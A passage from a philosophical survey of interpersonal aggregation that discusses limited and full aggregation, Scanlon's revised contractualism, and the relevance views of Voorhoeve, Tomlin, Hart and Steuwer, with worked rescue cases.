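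Like the harmless-looking snap, each press cures one headache and gives one other person a one-in-*N* chance of death, whichever other buttons you press. So you may press each button. But if you press them all, every ticket has a holder, so one death is certain rather than 63 percent likely. You have then done exactly what you were forbidden to do with a single snap.

Three assumptions connect the small choices to the forbidden one:

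- Pressing a button in the corridor is permissible if the same act would be permissible on its own.
- If every press is permissible, so is pressing them all.
- If you may reach a result through a series of choices, you may also choose it directly.

Wu thinks limited aggregationists have to reject this combination, and he shows that the problem doesn't depend on risk. He uses his verdicts about lives, arms and fingers to imagine a rescuer who knows she will have to choose between islands three times.

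| Day | She can save | Or she can save | Limited aggregationist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | 1 life |

By Wednesday evening she has saved one life, forty arms and 1,600 fingers. If she had made the opposite choice each day, she would have saved two lives, eighty arms and 3,200 fingers, twice as many of each.

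Wu answers that a limited aggregationist can think about choices over time in two ways, and should settle on one. If the rescuer looks only at the people she can affect today, she should make the choices in the table. Tuesday's islanders give her no reason to act differently on Monday, because nothing she does on Monday affects them. If she compares whole plans, she should save the larger totals, even though each day's act would be wrong on its own.

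Horton objects to each approach, and Wu adapts both objections to the islands. If the rescuer takes each day separately, she would have to change her mind if she could save either complete set on Monday. It seems odd that she must save half as many people just because the rescues take three days. If she plans ahead, her choice on Monday may depend on whether her weak heart will last until Wednesday, which also seems odd. Wu replies that each objection relies on the way of thinking behind the other approach, so neither should worry someone who has firmly chosen one of the approaches.

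He also points out that other moral beliefs lead to the same pattern. Perhaps you ought to bear one extra second of great pain to spare a hundred strangers an hour of it each. But bearing about 950 million such seconds would mean spending thirty years in agony, which morality surely doesn't require.

Wu is right that limited aggregationists aren't alone here, but the comparison may not help them much. You may refuse the thirty years because it is your own life. The rescuer gives up nothing, so she has no such excuse for saving half as many people. Planning ahead looks like the better option for her, and for a health service that knows roughly which patients to expect. Either would then have to admit that the right way to treat Monday's patients can depend on who falls ill on Wednesday. (Horton has a separate argument about combining groups of people, to which Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s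 Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, replies.)

Full aggregationists don't have this problem. Let *h* be how bad a headache is and *d* how bad a death is. A full aggregationist presses one button if *h* is greater than *d*/*N*, and presses all of them if *N* × *h* is greater than *d*. These conditions are equivalent, so full aggregationists never approve of every step and then condemn the result.

### Leaving Jones where he is

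The drawback of this consistency is that enough viewers would justify leaving Jones in pain. A real audience might even be large enough, judging by the risks people take every day. Suppose each of a hundred million viewers would rather run a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of an hour of Jones's shocks than miss fifteen minutes of the match. This preference doesn't seem strange, since driving a few miles to watch with friends probably carries a greater risk of something worse. If the preference correctly reflects how bad missing those fifteen minutes is for each viewer, their losses add up to more than his.

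Full aggregationists would likewise have to tell Fred to leave the baby and catch his train if the town were big enough. Norcross, who thinks we should always bring about the best outcome, goes further and concludes that we could kill an innocent person to cure enough headaches. Other full aggregationists needn't agree because, as he acknowledges, someone can think the headaches are worse than the death and still believe in a rule against killing.

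The usual defence is that our reactions to these cases are unreliable because we can't grasp such large numbers. Dougherty suspects that he imagines a million people in much the same way as he imagines a billion. But he also distrusts his intuitions about tiny risks, since a one-in-a-billion risk feels to him like no risk at all. We also have a motive to approve of small risks, because we take them all the time and don't want to think we are doing wrong. If we stopped approving of them, we would have to give up serving raw fish to guests or driving friends to the airport.

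So distrust of our reactions doesn't clearly favour full aggregation. The viewers' willingness to run a small risk may show that they mind it less than missing part of the match, but Jones is already trapped under the equipment, not choosing whether to take a risk. A limited aggregationist can accept everything the viewers say about their own preferences without agreeing that he should stay there.

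## Scanlon's contractualism and its revision in 2025

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon let people reject a principle only for personal reasons, a limit Parfit called the *individualist restriction*. It supports freeing Jones because each viewer can set only her own objection against his, so the audience's losses are never added together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reasonable person as withdrawing her objection when she sees that someone else's is more pressing. Contractualists can allow for this because they start from reasons, and a person's reasons can depend on what other people stand to lose. Utilitarians start from pleasures and pains, which nobody can withdraw in this way, so they need some way of adding them up.

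A personal reason doesn't have to be about well-being. If an official assigned a burden by race, the people who got it could object to how they were chosen, even if a random draw would have burdened them just as much. Scanlon relied on a similar objection about treatment when he first tried to explain why numbers matter in the rocks case.

### The extra swimmer

The swimmers on the rocks all have equally strong objections, and any principle other than a coin toss would give somebody less than an even chance of rescue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the coin toss therefore seems to be the only principle that nobody can reasonably reject.

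Scanlon tried to avoid this result in 1998 with a *tie-breaking argument*. Suppose A is on one rock and B is on the other. Their claims balance, so the lifeguard may go to either. Now suppose C is on the rock with B. If the lifeguard may still go to either rock, C can complain that her presence makes no difference to his decision, although her life matters as much as anyone else's. Scanlon concluded that C must be able to break the tie. Her complaint seems personal because it is about how the lifeguard treats her.

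Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that the argument lets in a combined claim. C's claim is no stronger than A's and tips the balance only because B's claim has already cancelled A's, so B's and C's claims together defeat A's. Scanlon now accepts that neither B nor C has a sufficient reason of her own to reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save A. He also thinks that C's complaint about making no difference is a criticism of comparing people one against one, rather than a further personal reason. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, discussed Otsuka's criticism of her argument and Scanlon's, and found that the dispute involves different conceptions of pairwise comparison.

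The tie-breaking argument has other problems. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, points out that C's presence would also make a difference in a weighted lottery, so her complaint doesn't show that the lifeguard must go straight to the larger group. Her complaint would also be no stronger if she were one of a billion people on her rock, although many of us think each person has a stronger claim when the rescuer would abandon a billion people to save one.

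The tie-breaking argument faces a further problem when the harms are unequal. If enough cases of paraplegia are to outweigh a death, some number of them must be able to tie with it. But then it is hard to see why enough headaches couldn't also tie with a death. Scanlon answered in 1998 that a lesser harm counts only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Zhang replies that Scanlon didn't explain what makes a harm relevant, or show that contractualists may add up even relevant harms. Anyone who could do both would no longer need the tie-breaking argument.

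### Parfit's patients

In a 2016 talk in Bern, *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit argued that Scanlon should drop the individualist restriction. He imagined doctors choosing which of several 25-year-old patients to treat.

In Parfit's first case, without treatment, Jack will die at 30 and the other patients at 70. The doctors can either give Jack forty more years or give each of the others five. If we compare Jack with each of the other patients separately, the doctors should treat Jack. Parfit found this conclusion fairly plausible even with twenty or more other patients, but too extreme with very many.

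In the second case, everyone will die at 30 without treatment. The doctors can let Jack live to 70, or they can let everyone, including Jack, live to 35. Jack still has far more at stake than any other patient. On the one-to-one view, the doctors should treat only him, even if a million others would each have gained five years. Parfit called this conclusion clearly false.

Parfit thought the shared treatment would be better even with only six or seven other patients. With seven, it adds forty years of life in total, the same as treating Jack alone. With six, it adds only thirty-five, so he wasn't just choosing the larger total. He also cared how evenly the doctors shared the years.

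Jack could gain forty years in both cases, but only in the first would he end up much worse off than the others. Parfit concluded that utilitarians are right to count numbers but make a mistake in ignoring how benefits and burdens are distributed. He wanted Scanlon to give more weight to the claims of people who are badly off and to let each patient make a claim on behalf of her whole group.

The second case is a serious problem for one-to-one comparison, but Parfit's remedy might not protect Jones. Giving him extra weight because he is in agony raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh his claim. If that extra weight is finite and the viewers' losses still add up, a large enough audience will still outweigh it.

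### What Scanlon changed

Scanlon presented a draft of *Contractualism and Intuitionism* at a New York University colloquium in October 2025. There seems to be no published version or reply yet, and he may still change the details.

In 2025, Scanlon called the "strictly bilateral" reading of his theory a mistake. On that reading, we judge one person's reason for rejecting a principle against only the strongest single reason on the other side. Scanlon used to think the only problem with this was that it gave the wrong answer in the rocks case, but he now thinks it also conflicts with contractualism itself. Contractualists want principles they can justify in light of everyone's reasons, and considering only one opposing reason ignores the rest.

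Scanlon still thinks that only personal reasons can be grounds for rejecting a principle, but he has changed his view of what a person has to consider before she rejects one. He gives the example of a father deciding whether to stay at work and revise a paper. His wife would like help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. The two reasons together might be enough to bring him home even if neither would be enough alone.

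Reasons can add up in the same way for the swimmer who is alone. If he rejects a principle that sends the boat to the five, five people will drown. Each of those deaths gives him a reason not to reject it, and he has to consider all of them. He doesn't need to imagine a single loss five times as bad as his own.

To explain why these reasons defeat the lone swimmer's, Scanlon borrows an idea from Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar. Kumar says that equal reasons on opposite sides can "neutralise" each other. Kamm prefers to say that they balance, because a balanced reason is still a reason. Scanlon says that they "counterbalance" each other. The lone swimmer's reason to live counterbalances that of one person in the larger group, but he has no further reason to counterbalance those of the other four, so the lifeguard may save the five. This assumes that the reasons are equal, which might not be true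 if the people on one rock were much younger.

### Four people against three

It is harder to show that the lifeguard *must* save the larger group. Someone in that group would have to be able to reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save the smaller one. Scanlon considers a case with W, X, Y and Z in the larger group and A, B and C in the smaller.

Suppose W objects to a principle that lets the lifeguard save the three. Her reason is that she would drown. But if her objection succeeds, A, B and C will drown. W's reason balances A's but leaves B's and C's unopposed, so her objection looks unreasonable. She can't add the reasons of X, Y and Z to her own, because those reasons are not about her life.

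Scanlon's solution is to consider everything that would follow if W's objection succeeded. A, B and C would drown, but X, Y and Z would live. The three reasons on each side balance, so W's own reason is enough. X, Y and Z can each make the same argument.

The same method shows why A can't reject a principle that requires the lifeguard to save the four. B and C would also live if A's objection succeeded, but their reasons counterbalance those of only two of the four. That leaves A's single reason against the reasons of the other two.

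| Person objecting | Principle | Others who would live if the objection succeeded | People who would drown if it succeeded | Is the person's own reason enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | The lifeguard may save the three | X, Y, Z | A, B, C | Yes |
| A | The lifeguard must save the four | B, C | W, X, Y, Z | No |

Scanlon admits that the resulting asymmetry may seem surprising. Reasons *against* rejecting a principle add up, because the person thinking of rejecting it has to consider them all, but reasons *for* rejecting it don't, because they belong to different people. The others on W's rock weaken the reasons against her objecting, but they don't give her a stronger reason to want to live.

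It is debatable whether this answers Otsuka. W's objection still succeeds only because X, Y and Z are there. If contractualists may never let the success of one person's objection depend on other people's claims, the new argument fails for much the same reason as the old one. Scanlon thinks it is enough that W's ground for objecting is her own. This seems reasonable, but the lifeguard makes the same choice as he would if he simply counted the people he could save.

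The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked who is wronged when a rescuer saves the smaller of two groups. Scanlon answers that the rescuer wrongs each person in the larger group, since each of them could have rejected any principle that allowed this choice. The rescuer therefore wrongs more people if the larger group grows.

The argument also depends on everyone having the same amount at stake. To apply it to one death and many cases of paraplegia, we would need to know how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance a death. Suppose ten do. If eleven people face paraplegia, each can say that the other ten counterbalance the death and that her own reason remains. The rescuer should then help the eleven.

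Scanlon can deal with Parfit's million patients in the same way. Any one of them can object to treating Jack alone, because the other patients' lost years more than counterbalance Jack's. Nobody has to object on behalf of the group, provided that losing five years of life is serious enough to count against Jack's larger loss. But unless something stops smaller losses from counting, the losses of enough football viewers could counterbalance Jones's.

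### The viewers' reasons

Scanlon now thinks he should have dealt with Jones's case by asking when many lesser reasons can counterbalance a weightier one. He now answers that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. Relevance depends partly on how serious a loss is, but also on what someone is deciding and on the relationship between the people involved. For instance, the father's reasons for going home matter as much as they do because they concern his wife and daughter.

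Viewers have a relationship with the television company, which has led them to expect an uninterrupted match. Some may have planned their evening around it or paid for a cable service. They can therefore object both to missing the football and to the company breaking a commitment. Scanlon compares the second objection to asking whether a third person's need is a good enough reason to break a promise. He thinks Jones's pain is clearly a good enough reason to disappoint the viewers. The company then no longer owes them an uninterrupted match, so they have no claims based on that commitment to add up.

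Routine maintenance doesn't cancel the company's obligations in this way, which explains why the number of viewers should affect when the company does it.

Scanlon then considers viewers to whom nobody has made a commitment. He thinks that if it is reasonable to reject a principle that leaves Jones in pain even when someone has made a commitment to the viewers, it is also reasonable when the viewers are unrelated strangers with only passing enjoyment at stake. This explains why viewers could have a claim in one decision and none in another.

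This argument has a gap. Suppose an ambulance driver has promised to collect someone who will otherwise lose the use of her legs, and then hears about a person who will die without help. Saving the life seems a good enough reason to break the promise. But if the driver had made the same promise to a thousand people facing paralysis, their claims shouldn't all disappear just because saving a life would justify breaking a promise to any one of them alone. Scanlon needs to explain why the viewers' claims disappear and these do not. He can't just say that fifteen minutes of football is trivial beside an hour of agony, because that is the judgement he needs to explain.

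Scanlon admits that he has no general account of relevance and that what counts as relevant is "broadly speaking a moral question". He doesn't think this makes contractualism circular if contractualists can answer the question by asking what people could reasonably reject. He believes they can do so when the company has made a commitment, but accepts that this may not work more generally. He concedes that if relevance is a moral question, his attempt to explain right and wrong through individuals' reasons is weaker.

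He also knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a smaller number of greater ones. Contractualists need somewhat less from such an account than utilitarians do, because they don't have to put every benefit on a common numerical scale. But they do have to say whether a particular reason is good enough given the reasons against it. For now, someone choosing between one death and a thousand cases of paralysis has to make that judgement without a formula.

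### Zhang's alternative

Zhang tries to explain why cases of paraplegia can be weighed against a life but headaches can't. He keeps the individualist restriction but points out that people can have personal reasons to want a rule that takes numbers into account.

Zhang's explanation of the headaches begins with a stamp collector who needs $900 for a rare stamp and could inherit the money early by hiding his uncle's asthma medication. Most of us would say that the stamp gives him no reason at all to let his uncle die. Zhang calls such a reason *disabled*, meaning that it normally has force but has none in this situation.

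He thinks the value at stake can disable a reason, and illustrates this with a Rembrandt painting. A parent struggling to support her family might sell it to a buyer who plans to destroy it. She may have misjudged how valuable it is, but her family's needs are a real reason to sell. Someone who folds up the painting to steady a wobbly table hasn't understood what kind of value it has. Zhang thinks that letting a person die to prevent any number of headaches is the same kind of mistake as using the painting to steady the table.

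He prefers this to Voorhoeve's test, on which a weaker claim counts if its holder could permissibly put it before the stronger one. Suppose someone has solemnly promised to save B's life even if she loses both arms by doing so. She may not be allowed to favour her arms, but a third party choosing between saving her arms and saving B's life should surely still count the loss of her arms.

For equal harms, Zhang replaces the tie-breaking argument with one about *equal consideration*. Suppose the lifeguard saves A and lets B and C drown. B's life is just as important as A's, so she can ask why he was willing to save A when that meant two deaths, but not to save her, along with C, when that meant only one.

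This complaint refers to numbers, but B makes it on her own behalf. It also gets stronger as her group grows. If she were one of a million, the lifeguard would have given up a million lives for A while refusing to give up a single life for B. A weighted lottery wouldn't answer this complaint, because B isn't complaining that she made no difference.

When the harms are unequal, Zhang thinks that what we give up for each person shouldn't be out of proportion to what she has at stake. If we let enough people become paraplegic to save one life, they can complain that we give up far more for that person than the difference between death and paraplegia can justify. People with headaches can't make this complaint against someone whose life is in danger, because the value of that life disables their reasons.

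Zhang's argument gives each person a clearer complaint than the tie-breaking argument did, but it won't persuade Taurek. B's complaint assumes that giving up two lives is giving up more than one, which Taurek denied. Zhang accepts that many headaches might be worse in total than a death, so he needn't reject any step in Norcross's spectrum argument. He denies only that the total settles what we should do. He still doesn't provide a way to tell whether the value of a life disables a given harm between a headache and paraplegia.

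His view also has a surprising consequence in a case from Kamm, where a rescuer can either save A's life or save B's life and cure C's sore throat. Zhang thinks A's and B's claims offset each other, and the sore throat can't break the tie because it is irrelevant to either person's claim. The rescuer may therefore save A, and Zhang accepts this however many sore throats she could cure by saving B. This is harder to accept than freeing Jones at once, because one person will die whichever choice she makes, so curing the sore throats wouldn't lead to any more deaths.

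## Limited aggregation: counting only claims that are strong enough

Scanlon thinks that lesser losses add up only if they are relevant, but he has no general account of relevance. Voorhoeve proposed one in 2014, as part of a view he calls *Aggregate Relevant Claims*. Much of the later debate consists of attempts to refute or revise this view.

The underlying idea comes from Kamm, whose Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), holds that some gains and losses are too small to affect a decision when other people have much more at stake. Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) notes that she supports it with cases like the sore throat, where, without the principle, a trivial benefit would decide which of two dying people gets a drug. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, Kamm was also the first to outline how to combine adding up claims with comparing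 people in pairs, and Voorhoeve then worked out the details.

### Voorhoeve's five clauses

The view has five parts:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the lower the level of well-being she would start from.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
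5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighting each by its strength.

The strength of a person's claim depends on both how badly off they are and how much they could gain, and neither factor always takes priority. Someone who is fairly well off but could gain a great deal may have a stronger claim than someone who is badly off but could gain only a little, so the worst-off person doesn't always have the strongest claim.

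Suppose, for illustration, that a death has strength 100, a case of paralysis 50 and a headache 0.001, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim it competes with. When a life is at stake, the threshold is 10. Paralysis is above it, so two cases of paralysis tie with a death and three outweigh it by 150 to 100.

A headache is ten thousand times too weak to count against a death. If we added everything up, a billion headaches would come to a million, as much as ten thousand deaths. With the threshold, no number of headaches counts against a death.

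The threshold depends on the strongest competing claim. If the worst loss on the other side were a stubbed toe of strength 0.005, a claim would need a strength of only 0.0005 to count, and six headaches would outweigh the toe. A fixed threshold would treat the headaches the same way whatever they were weighed against.

There are simpler ways to stop headaches from outweighing a life, but they have worse problems. One is to treat death as infinitely bad, but then no number of cases of paralysis could outweigh one death. Another is to add up every claim but cap the total badness of any one kind of harm. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, points out that each extra victim would then matter less than the one before. A rescuer already saving enough people from a severe disability would have more reason to cure a headache than to save one more person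 from the disability.

### Putting oneself in the other person's place

Adding up claims and comparing people one against one are both ways of treating people as equals, and Voorhoeve thinks we have legitimate reasons to do both. He lets us add up claims unless that would take us too far from the one-against-one result. He determines how far is too far by looking at each comparison from the point of view of the person with the weaker claim.

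Voorhoeve imagines a man who will become paraplegic unless he uses his own resources to prevent it. He could use them instead to cure a stranger's fatal illness. It would be admirable to save the stranger, but Voorhoeve thinks the man does nothing wrong by preventing his own paraplegia. If he faced only a headache, he would have to save the stranger.

On this test, a claim is relevant if its holder could permissibly put it before the strongest competing claim. We imagine that the holder cares about himself as much as morality allows, and about the stranger with the competing claim only as much as it requires. If we imagine being the man facing paraplegia and then the dying person, we can sympathise with each for wanting to come first. There is no such conflict between a person with a headache and the dying person, since both should agree that the dying person comes first.

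Steuwer turns this into an answer that a rescuer could give to someone with a headache. The rescuer could say that this person would not have been allowed to rescue themselves, even with all the special concern they may have for themselves, so they can't complain that a rescuer with no such concern for them didn't do it.

Halstead objects that this assumes what it needs to prove. A person with a headache should give way if we compare her alone with the dying person, but full aggregationists deny that we should compare her alone when a billion others also have headaches. Voorhoeve replies that he assumes, rather than argues, that one-against-one comparisons have some merit, and uses the test to identify which departures from them are especially serious. This reply is fair, but it gives full aggregationists no new reason to change their minds.

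The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes the more practical objection that public health systems treat minor ailments when they could spend the money on life-threatening ones, and few people protest. Voorhoeve answers that a cold can turn into a dangerous lung infection, so treating colds in a large population may prevent some serious harm. Citizens may also be willing to pay more for a service that treats their minor complaints, in which case treating them takes no money from people who are dying.

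When claims do compete, Voorhoeve thinks public opinion supports his view. In 1990, Oregon officials setting priorities for Medicaid, the American public health programme for poor people, recommended capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective. There was a public outcry. The outcry counts against full aggregation, but it doesn't show that people accept Voorhoeve's view, because someone who thought that no number of lesser harms could outweigh a death would have been just as angry.

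### Groups with mixed claims

So far, everyone in a group has had the same amount at stake. In real life, even people with the same illness are rarely affected equally. Tomlin noticed that the fourth clause becomes ambiguous when groups are mixed, because there are two claims we could use as the yardstick:

- *Anchor by Strength* compares each claim with the strongest claim in either group.
- *Anchor by Competition* compares each claim with the strongest claim in the other group.

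Tomlin tests Anchor by Strength with a case in which a lifeboat crew can reach either a hundred people facing mild impairments or ten people facing severe ones. Suppose a mild impairment has strength 5 and a severe one 20. The hundred win by 500 to 200, so the crew set off towards them. They then learn that someone in that group is dying. The death raises the threshold for counting a claim to 10, which excludes the mild impairments. Only the one death now counts against the ten severe impairments, so the crew must turn back and help the ten, even though the larger group now has more at stake.

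Anchor by Competition avoids this, because the mild impairments compete only with the severe ones. But suppose the choice is between one dying person and six people facing severe impairments, who win by 120 to 100. Five people with mild impairments then join the dying person's group, and a billion join the other group. The five count because the worst loss they compete with is a severe impairment, while the billion don't because they compete with a death. The dying person's group now wins by 125 to 120.

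| Group A | Group B | Anchor by Strength | Anchor by Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mild | 10 severe | A, 500 to 200 | A, 500 to 200 |
| 100 mild, 1 death | 10 severe | B, 200 to 100 | A, 600 to 200 |
| 1 death | 6 severe | B, 120 to 100 | B, 120 to 100 |
| 1 death, 5 mild | 6 severe, 1 billion mild | B, 120 to 100 | A, 125 to 120 |

Each rule violates a principle that is hard to give up. Anchor by Strength violates what Tomlin calls the *Principle of Addition*, that adding a claim to a group can't make the group less worth saving. Anchor by Competition violates *Equal Consideration for Equal Claims*, because it counts some mild impairments and ignores others that are equally mild.

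Switching between the two rules doesn't solve the problem, since both can fail in the same case. Suppose group A has ten claims of 20 and group B has a hundred claims of 5. B wins by 500 to 200. Now add one claim of 100 to A and two claims of 110 to B. The new claims might belong to three people facing death, with the two in B having slightly more to lose. B has gained more and stronger claims than A, so it should win more easily than before.

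But B's hundred small claims now compete with a claim of 100, which raises their threshold to 10, so they no longer count. A's claims of 20 do count, because even against a claim of 110 their threshold is only 11. A therefore wins by 300 to 220 on either of Tomlin's two yardsticks.

It is hard to defend this result by appealing to respect for the dying, even if it would be disrespectful to let the person in A die for the sake of mild impairments. Two people with even stronger claims die in B because of a rule meant to protect people like them.

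Tomlin considers other rules, including one on which a claim counts if it passes the competition test or is at least as strong as one that does. Suppose we can save one person from death or thirty others from mild impairments, and that a death has a weight of 100 and a mild impairment a weight of 5. The impairments don't count, so we save the dying person. But if someone facing a mild impairment joins his group, her claim counts, because it competes only with other mild impairments. The other thirty then count too, so his group loses by 150 to 105 and he dies. Tomlin fears that no rule of this kind will work. If a rule applies one standard to every claim, adding a claim to a group can harm that group, and if it applies several, equally strong claims may not count equally.

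Mann (2020) replies in *The Relevance View* that Voorhoeve's principles are consistent once we clarify them. She defends Anchor by Competition and thinks a similar reply would work against other arguments based on mixed groups. In *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, Mann (2022) argues that a claim is a reason to choose one option *rather than* a particular alternative, which suggests why one might accept unequal treatment of equal claims. Curing a headache may be a reason to choose an option over saving a finger but no reason to choose it over saving a life. If so, we can have different reasons to help two people with the same mild impairment, because helping each means giving up something different.

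This makes the principle less arbitrary, but the result with the billion people is still hard to believe. The six people facing severe impairments were already going to be saved, yet five people on the other side can reverse that decision even when a billion more people join the six. Even so, the debate hasn't moved away from Voorhoeve's version, which Mann (2026) takes as the starting point for a doctoral thesis that develops and defends the idea of relevance.

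### Matching claims one by one

Both of Tomlin's rules use *global relevance*, meaning they decide once, for the whole choice, whether a claim counts. The philosopher Victor Tadros instead proposes *local relevance*, where a claim can be relevant to one opposing claim and irrelevant to another. On his view, a mild impairment can't help to outweigh a death, but it can still count against a severe impairment on the same side as that death.

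Van Gils, partly in joint work with Tomlin, turned the idea into a procedure called *sequential claims-matching*. We start with the strongest claim and match it with relevant claims from the other group. We then set the matched claims aside and repeat the process with the strongest remaining claim.

This gives the right answer when the new claims join groups A and B. B's two claims of 110 match A's claim of 100 and six of A's claims of 20, because both sides come to 220. A has four claims of 20 left, worth 80. B still has a hundred claims of 5, which are relevant to claims of 20 and are worth 500, so B wins.

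But matching the strongest claims first goes wrong in other cases. In *Always Aggregate* (2018), Horton argued that every form of limited aggregation faces one of two problems. Either a winning group can become a losing one after gaining more than its rival, or two losing groups can win when combined. Hart illustrates the first problem, the "first horn" of the dilemma, with two hospital wards.

Suppose Ward A has a dying man, and Ward B has a thousand people who will each lose a finger. Hart stipulates that one death matches two cases of paraplegia, four lost limbs or eight lost fingers. But lost fingers are irrelevant to a death, so we treat Ward A. Then a hundred people facing paraplegia arrive in Ward A, and five people facing the loss of a limb arrive in Ward B. If we match the death first, four of the lost limbs cancel it. That leaves a hundred cases of paraplegia against one lost limb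 and a thousand lost fingers. Four hundred lost fingers are enough to match the paraplegia, so we treat Ward B.

A hundred people joined Ward A and five joined Ward B. Each of the hundred had more to lose than any of the five, yet these additions caused Ward A to lose the resources. Hart thinks we should abandon any view with this consequence, and he is surely right.

#### Steuwer's veto

Steuwer keeps the matching procedure, which he calls *balancing*, but adds a global condition. He starts from the idea that we owe a respectful explanation to everyone we fail to save. We can tell a dying man that we had to save many people from paraplegia, but not that we were preventing headaches. In Steuwer's view, *Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims*, a person with a strong claim can therefore veto any type of claim that is irrelevant to hers, if counting it would mean she isn't saved.

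The veto solves the problem with the wards because the dying man can stop the fingers from counting against him. It also solves the lifeboat problem, where the mild impairments count in the dying person's favor. She has no reason to veto them, so the crew can keep going.

The veto brings back the problem with groups A and B. The person in A with a claim of 100 can veto the hundred claims of 5, since she would live if they didn't count. A then wins, although B gained more. Hart raises this objection with similar cases.

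He also thinks the veto treats people with weaker claims as mere instruments. Suppose we can help either a dying person and twenty people who will each lose a hand, or two people facing paraplegia and nineteen who will each lose a hand. The two cases of paraplegia balance the death, so the extra hand decides in favour of the dying person's group. If two more people about to lose a hand join the other group, the dying person can veto all the claims about hands, and the result is a tie. Steuwer could reply that the dying person has a complaint only when weaker claims work against her. But it's hard to explain to people who may lose a hand that their claims count only as long as they help someone else.

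#### Hart's closest match

Hart's own solution is to change the order of matching, starting with equal claims, then nearly equal ones, and only then claims that are further apart. In the hospital, we match the lost limbs with cases of paraplegia before comparing them with the death. Ward B then has nothing left that can match the death, so the dying man's ward takes priority. This order also gives the right result for groups A and B. The claim of 100 matches one claim of 110, and the claims of 5 more than match the claims of 20, so B still has an unmatched claim of 110.

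Hart argues that this order is more respectful too. If we can't save someone from paraplegia, it's better to tell her that we were saving other people from paraplegia than that we were saving other people's fingers. This works well in his cases, but it means whether someone is saved can depend on how similar other people's injuries are to hers.

He also uses two thresholds to deal with ties. Suppose each group includes one dying person, and the second also includes a hundred people who will each lose a hand. If lost hands are irrelevant to a death, a global rule would have us toss a coin. That seems wrong, since we could save a life and a hundred hands by helping the second group. Local relevance lets the hands break the tie, but it would also let a single sore throat break it.

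Hart wants the hands to count but not the sore throat. He distinguishes a dying person's claim to be saved from her weaker claim to an equal chance of being saved. Once the two deaths have cancelled out, only the claim to an equal chance remains, and a lost hand is serious enough to outweigh it. On the earlier scale, a claim might need a strength of 10 to compete with a death but only 1 to break a tie between two deaths. A lost hand, with a strength of 8, could then break the tie even though it couldn't compete with a death.

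### When two losing groups become a winner

Matching by closeness still doesn't resolve the second horn of Horton's dilemma. Suppose the same patients are in four wards. Ward A has the dying man, Ward B has the five people facing the loss of a limb, Ward C has the hundred facing paraplegia, and Ward D has the thousand who will each lose a finger.

| Choice | Who should get the resources |
|---|---|
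| A or B | B, because five limbs outweigh one death |
| C or D | D, because a thousand fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia |
| A and C together, or B and D together | A and C |

Ward B beats ward A, and ward D beats ward C. But if the hospital merges A with C and B with D, A and C together beat B and D together. This violates a principle Hart calls *Weak Additivity*.

He then shows that no limited aggregationist can avoid breaking it. If we compare A with D, saving the dying man beats saving the fingers. If we compare C with B, preventing a hundred cases of paraplegia beats saving five limbs. A and C win these comparisons, but they lost the others, so whatever we do after the merger contradicts one pair of verdicts. Steuwer makes the same argument with different numbers.

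Horton's dilemma is therefore not really a dilemma, since everyone who accepts these four verdicts must break Weak Additivity, whether or not they avoid the first problem. Hart argues that this is tolerable because we already know that things can be worth more or less in combination. A bookend is more useful with its partner, and weaker footballers who play well together can beat a team of stars. Claims can affect each other too. When the wards merge, the lost limbs must be weighed against the cases of paraplegia as well as the death, so they can no longer cancel the death.

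But if claims can affect each other in this way, it isn't obvious why a group should never lose by gaining more than its rival. Hart answers with the idea of *dominance*. When B gained two claims of 110 and A gained one claim of 100, B's gains were better in both number and strength. Nothing offset that advantage, so we would have to ignore it to let B lose. When the wards merge, one side gains more people and the other gains people with more to lose, so it is less surprising that the result can change.

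Horton tries to make the merger look absurd with an example involving two pairs of buttons. You can save A or B with the buttons on your left, and C or D with the buttons on your right. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you make two separate choices and save B and then D. If your arms were slightly longer, you could save A and C together. Horton thinks it would be ridiculous for the right choice to depend on the length of your arms.

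Hart agrees that it would be, but says the length of your arms is irrelevant. With the buttons, you can save B and still choose freely between C and D. After the merger, you can't save B without also saving D. We should treat the choices as one only when they restrict each other like this.

That deals with the arms, but the merger still has an odd effect. Before it, the hospital can treat A and C but treats B and D instead. After it, the hospital can still treat either pair, but now treats A and C. The merger only rules out treating A with D or B with C, which the hospital wasn't going to do anyway. It is hard to see why the dying man's treatment should depend on this administrative change.

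Voorhoeve defends this kind of dependence on options that we don't take. Suppose you have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker for a few months. You would rather live alone, and you may, because taking someone in would be a real burden. Then a friend asks to stay, as you once promised he could. You may not turn him away just to live alone, but you may turn him away to take in the asylum seeker. Since you now have to share your home anyway, you take in the asylum seeker. Your friend never stays, but because he asked, you may no longer live alone.

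The example shows that an option can matter even if we don't choose it. This explains why being able to save a dying person might rule out saving fingers instead of limbs, even if we then save the limbs and not him. (Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve still doesn't solve the problems caused by cyclical choices.) The example helps less with the merged wards, where nobody has made a new request or been newly injured. Hart seems right that a limited aggregationist can accept the second horn, since the four verdicts behind it are the ones that make the view attractive. But the second horn is still a disadvantage, and full aggregationists avoid it.

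### Where the threshold comes from

With a threshold of one tenth, eleven claims of 10 outweigh a death, but a billion claims of 9.9 don't. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in what each person stands to lose could matter so much.

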